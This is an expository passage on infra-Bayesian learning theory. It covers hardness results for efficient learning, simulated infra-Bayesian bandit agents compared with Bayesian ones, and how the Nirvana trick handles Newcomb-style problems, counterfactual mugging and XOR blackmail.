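Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. Kosoy and Pathak give an example, which lies outside the setting with balls and also uses cliques. There are $n$ points, and both the arms and the hypotheses are sets of $k$ points. In each round, the outcome assigns every pair of points a number between 0 and 1. If the true hypothesis is the set $U$, all pairs inside $U$ get the number 1, and nature chooses the other numbers. The reward is the average of the numbers for the pairs inside the set the agent picked.

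Planning is trivial, because an agent that knows $U$ picks $U$ and earns 1. Learning is also easy with unlimited computation. The agent can keep a list of the pairs that have never had a number below 1 and always pick $k$ points whose pairs are all on the list. Such a set always exists, since $U$ is one. Whenever the agent earns less than 1, it crosses at least one pair off the list. With 100 points and $k=10$, there are 4,950 pairs, and the 45 inside $U$ always stay on the list, so the agent loses reward in at most 4,905 rounds, however long the game lasts.

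Picking the set means finding a clique. Nature can take any graph that contains a clique of $k$ points and show it in every round, marking each joined pair of points with 1 and every other pair with 0. The agent sees the whole graph in the first round and learns nothing new after that. To earn a reward of 1, it has to find a clique of $k$ points, and a graph of 100 points has about 17 trillion sets of ten to search. An efficient learner would find a clique in polynomial time, which would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

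### What the hardness results leave open

The results all depend on the unproven assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms. They also concern whether one algorithm can be guaranteed to work on every problem in a family. An algorithm could fail on a few carefully constructed graphs and still be fast and accurate on the problems people meet in practice.

The proofs also don't rule out useful approximations. In the MAX-CUT construction with a cube, all the arms are nearly equally good. With 1,000 pairs, no policy can lose more than about 0.000125 a round, or 125 over a million rounds. The theorem shows only that an efficient learner can't reliably eliminate this loss. The doctor's problem is harder to approximate, because an efficient algorithm may have to lose a fixed amount on every patient, even if the doctor can order somewhat more tests than the best formula uses.

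Extra assumptions can also make a hard problem tractable. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Online Sparse Linear Regression with Improved Regret Bound* (Li and Liao, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the doctor's problem that works if the features satisfy a technical requirement, the compatibility condition. For learning against an adversary, another option is to restrict the adversary to distributions that don't concentrate too much probability on any small region. Kosoy and Pathak note that such distributions form a credal set, and that in ordinary online learning this restriction allows efficient learning if the learner can call a subroutine that optimises over the hypotheses. However, that learner knows the credal set in advance, and a learner in a robust bandit has to discover it.

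Kosoy and Pathak leave open which other classes have efficient learners. A class with an efficient learner needs structure that makes planning easy, but the clique example shows that this is not enough. They ask whether a planning subroutine and some natural set of other subroutines would always be enough for efficient learning. They also ask whether their methods could make Appel and Kosoy's general algorithms efficient.

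## Simulated infra-Bayesian agents

The implementation by Aryal and colleagues is much simpler than the algorithms in the theorems. Its agent chooses among a few actions with finitely many outcomes, and no action changes the situation in later rounds. A programmer writes down every hypothesis in advance.

For a bandit, the agent stores the number of pulls and rewards for each arm. A hypothesis consists of components, each with a fixed reward probability $p$. After $N$ pulls and $R$ rewards, a component has likelihood $p^R(1-p)^{N-R}$. The programmer can combine components in a classical mixture, whose weights the agent revises by Bayes' rule, or in a Knightian mixture, which has no weights and over whose members the agent takes the worst case.

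In each round, the agent calculates the worst-case expected reward of every policy on a finite list and follows the one with the highest value. It then updates with the rule that keeps track of branches that did not happen. Because this rule is linear, a set never gains new corners, so the agent needs to store only the corners it started with.

To check that the code handles the classical special case correctly, Aryal and colleagues ran the agent with a single-member set that matched the prior of an ordinary Bayesian agent. The two agents' regret curves were identical in four two-armed bandits with the same random seeds.

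### Two arms with shifting odds

In the first test with Knightian uncertainty, the left arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability in [0.3, 0.7], and the right arm does so with a probability in [0.4, 0.8]. Both probabilities can change every round in a way the agent doesn't know. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the lowest probabilities and always pulls the right arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Each classical agent is certain of one combination of extreme probabilities. For example, an agent that is certain of 0.7 on the left and 0.4 on the right always pulls the left arm.

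Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the better arm in the actual environment. The right arm's regret is highest, at 0.3 a round, when the chances are 0.7 on the left and 0.4 on the right. The left arm's regret is highest, at 0.5 a round, when they are 0.3 and 0.8. The paper plots these ranges with one simulated run per agent, so the result is a calculation from the endpoints of the two intervals.

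Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted chances would also choose the right arm, because the midpoints are 0.5 and 0.6. The test therefore shows only that some priors do worse than the worst-case rule.

Maximin minimises this kind of regret here because the two intervals have the same width, but it doesn't in general. In the wait-or-act problem with the interval [0.4, 0.95], the maximin agent chose the option with the larger possible shortfall. Measured against the maximin value instead, always pulling the right arm has no regret, and always pulling the left arm loses at most 0.1 a round.

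The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the right arm even if the left one kept giving more reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could make the left arm look attractive, then lower its chance of reward once the agent switched. But an agent can respond to evidence without giving up much of its guarantee. Over 10,000 rounds with two arms, Exp3 falls at most a few hundred units short of the better fixed arm in expectation, so even against an adversary it earns nearly the 4,000 units that the right arm guarantees. If the chance of reward were 0.7 on the left arm and 0.4 on the right throughout, the infra-Bayesian agent would fall 3,000 units short of the left arm. The experiment did not include an algorithm like Exp3.

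### A rare catastrophe

The agent does learn in the *trap bandit*. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000 at each pull. In a safe world it doesn't. (This isn't a trap in the learning-theoretic sense, because the harm ends with the round.)

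The published regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. With those values, the dangerous arm in a risky world yields $0.7-10=-9.3$ per pull on average, 9.6 less than the other arm.

The Bayesian agents start with a prior probability that the world is risky. The greedy version always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward. The other version uses Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. The infra-Bayesian agent has the same even odds about which arm is which, but it combines the safe and risky worlds in a Knightian mixture. Aryal and colleagues report these results:

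| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
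| 1% | Thompson, prior 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The catastrophe rates come in steps of half a percentage point, as they would with 200 runs per row.

Neither arm is ever worth more in a risky world than in a safe one, so the infra-Bayesian agent always plans for the risky world. Once it has evidence that one arm gives rewards more often, it prefers the other arm. In a risky world, it typically pulls the dangerous arm once and loses 9.6 by doing so. In a safe world, it typically gives up 0.4 in 99 of the 100 rounds, and earns about 30 instead of the 70 it could have earned. The greedy Bayesian with a 1 per cent prior mostly stays on the dangerous arm until a catastrophe proves that the world is risky.

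The table has no averages, and its 95th percentile leaves out the worst runs when only one world in 100 is risky, but we can estimate the average regret. In a risky world, an agent that stays on the dangerous arm until the first catastrophe pulls it about 63 times on average, which adds about 610 to its regret. If one world in 100 is risky, this raises the greedy Bayesian's average regret by about 6, to about 7, compared with almost 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent. If 99 worlds in 100 are risky and the Bayesian still has its 1 per cent prior, its average regret is about 600, compared with a few tens for the infra-Bayesian agent.

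The result depends heavily on that 1 per cent. Suppose a Bayesian thinks the world is risky with probability $\rho$, and that a given arm has a chance $q$ of being the one that pays more often. Its expected reward from that arm is

$$0.3+q\,(0.4-10\rho).$$

If $\rho$ is above 4 per cent, the Bayesian agent prefers the arm with the lower $q$, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. A Bayesian with a prior of 5 per cent would therefore have started out just as cautious.

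The infra-Bayesian agent's caution also comes from how the programmer grouped the worlds. By Kosoy's principle for grouping environments, "safe" and "risky" should be separate hypotheses with their own prior weights. Each hypothesis would then contain only one environment, so the infra-Bayesian agent would be identical to the greedy Bayesian. The experiment is a repeated version of the case where adding broken equipment to the set stopped the agent from acting.

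The experiment also does not test what happens when the true environment is missing from the agent's models, which is the problem that originally motivated the theory. Even the Bayesian agent with the bad prior gives the risky worlds a probability of 1 per cent, and it recovers after one catastrophe.

These simulations have only four possible worlds, and the programmer listed them all. Aryal and colleagues leave open how to scale the method to continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation, which is how neural networks handle problems too large to list. They also note that their regret bounds grow linearly with time. A large neural network has no explicit list of hypotheses to search for the worst case, so the simulations are at most weak evidence about whether the method could work in one.

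### Newcomb's problem

In the other main experiment, someone has predicted the agent's choice. Aryal and colleagues have in mind AI agents that deal with people, institutions and other AI systems, all of which may anticipate the agents' actions.

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds \$1, and the agent can take either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put \$10 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and nothing otherwise. The payoffs in dollars are:

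| | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 |

Two-boxing pays \$1 more whatever the opaque box holds. Causal decision theory ranks actions only by what they cause, so it recommends two-boxing. But if the predictor is always right, agents that one-box get \$10 and agents that two-box get \$1.

An ordinary environment responds only to the history and the agent's latest action, while the contents of this box depend on the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues build that dependence directly into the hypothesis. If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$ and the predictor has accuracy $\alpha$, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability $p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$. The agent's expected reward is then

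$$11-10\alpha+p\,(20\alpha-11).$$

When the accuracy $\alpha$ is 0.9, one-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing is worth 2. One-boxing is better whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy and earned the expected amount.

This confirms that the program can handle rewards that depend on the policy. But the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn and no unknown probabilities to be cautious about. Any program that maximised the same formula would make the same choice.

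### Nirvana

Diffractor and Vanessa had already found a way to represent such problems using only ordinary environments. For each deterministic policy, the hypothesis includes an environment with a prediction of that policy built in, and nature chooses among these environments. Without a further rule, nature can choose an environment whose prediction is false. The worst case is then 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so a maximin agent two-boxes.

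The *Nirvana trick* adds a rule that if the agent's action ever contradicts the built-in prediction, the agent enters a state of infinite reward. With a perfect predictor, the payoffs become:

| | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | infinite | 10 |
| Two-box | infinite | 1 | 1 |

Nature minimizes the agent's reward. The set still contains both environments, but for each policy only the one with the correct prediction can be the worst case, so the agent one-boxes.

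Infinite reward works only if policies are deterministic. An agent that flipped a coin would have some chance of contradicting either prediction, so its expected reward would be infinite in both environments, and it would prefer flipping the coin to either sensible option. Diffractor and Vanessa also describe a version in which Nirvana gives the maximum ordinary reward of 1 in every later round. This version covers fewer problems but fits better with learning theory.

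*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* does not use the special reward. If the agent contradicts the prediction, that branch's probability disappears, which represents a logical contradiction. The agent minimises loss and nature maximises it. A branch with no probability adds no loss, so nature again avoids false predictions. A learning agent whose hypothesis class includes this hypothesis must learn to one-box in repeated rounds to have low regret.

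### The comparison with evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected reward given that the agent takes it. A reader of the 2022 essay *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that the Nirvana trick is only this theory in disguise. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent that gives wrong predictions zero probability also compares \$10 with \$1 and one-boxes. The author agreed that the two make the same choice there but said they differ in *counterfactual mugging*.

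In that problem, a perfect predictor flips a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$100. On tails, it gives the agent \$10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $0.5\times10{,}000-0.5\times100=4{,}950$ dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, an evidential agent compares losing \$100 with losing nothing, and refuses. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because it still evaluates the whole policy, including the payoff on tails.

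Nature could try to harm the paying agent by falsely predicting that it will refuse. In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, the loss is 0 for receiving \$10,000, about 0.99 for receiving nothing and 1 for paying \$100. Under the false prediction, the agent gets nothing on tails, and the heads branch adds no loss because it disappears when the agent pays. The expected loss is then $0.5\times0.99=0.495$, slightly less than the 0.5 under the correct prediction, so nature predicts correctly. An agent that refuses has an expected loss of about 0.99.

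The theories also differ in *XOR blackmail*. A house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost \$1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the agent, sends a letter asking for \$1,000 if either the house has termites or the agent will pay, but not both. When the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so the evidential agent pays. But an agent with that policy gets the letter whenever the house has no termites, which is 99 per cent of the time. Its average loss is $0.99\times1{,}000+0.01\times1{,}000{,}000=10{,}990$ dollars. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay, so it loses \$10,000 on average.

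The reply to the objection is therefore correct, but it rests on these calculations. Aryal and colleagues did not simulate either problem.

### When the full box never appears

The Nirvana trick fails if the prediction concerns a situation that the agent never encounters. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the first box holds \$1, and the predictor puts \$100 in the second only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would do so should get \$100.

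As *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* explains, nature can instead choose the environment with the opposite prediction, where the second box is empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction or reaches Nirvana. It can guarantee at most \$1, by taking both boxes when the second is empty.

The theory's guarantees exclude such cases by requiring *pseudocausality*, which means roughly that the environment can't depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has zero probability. A little noise in the predictor restores this condition. If the predictor errs with some small probability $\varepsilon$, the full box sometimes appears even when nature has chosen the wrong prediction. The agent then has a chance of reaching Nirvana, where the reward is infinite, so even a small chance is enough to deter nature from choosing that prediction.

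If contradicted branches disappear instead, the agent needs repeated rounds for its guarantee to approach the larger prize. When nature repeats a false prediction for $n$ rounds, only a share $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of its probability remains. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent, this is 37 per cent after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500, so the agent needs hundreds of rounds.
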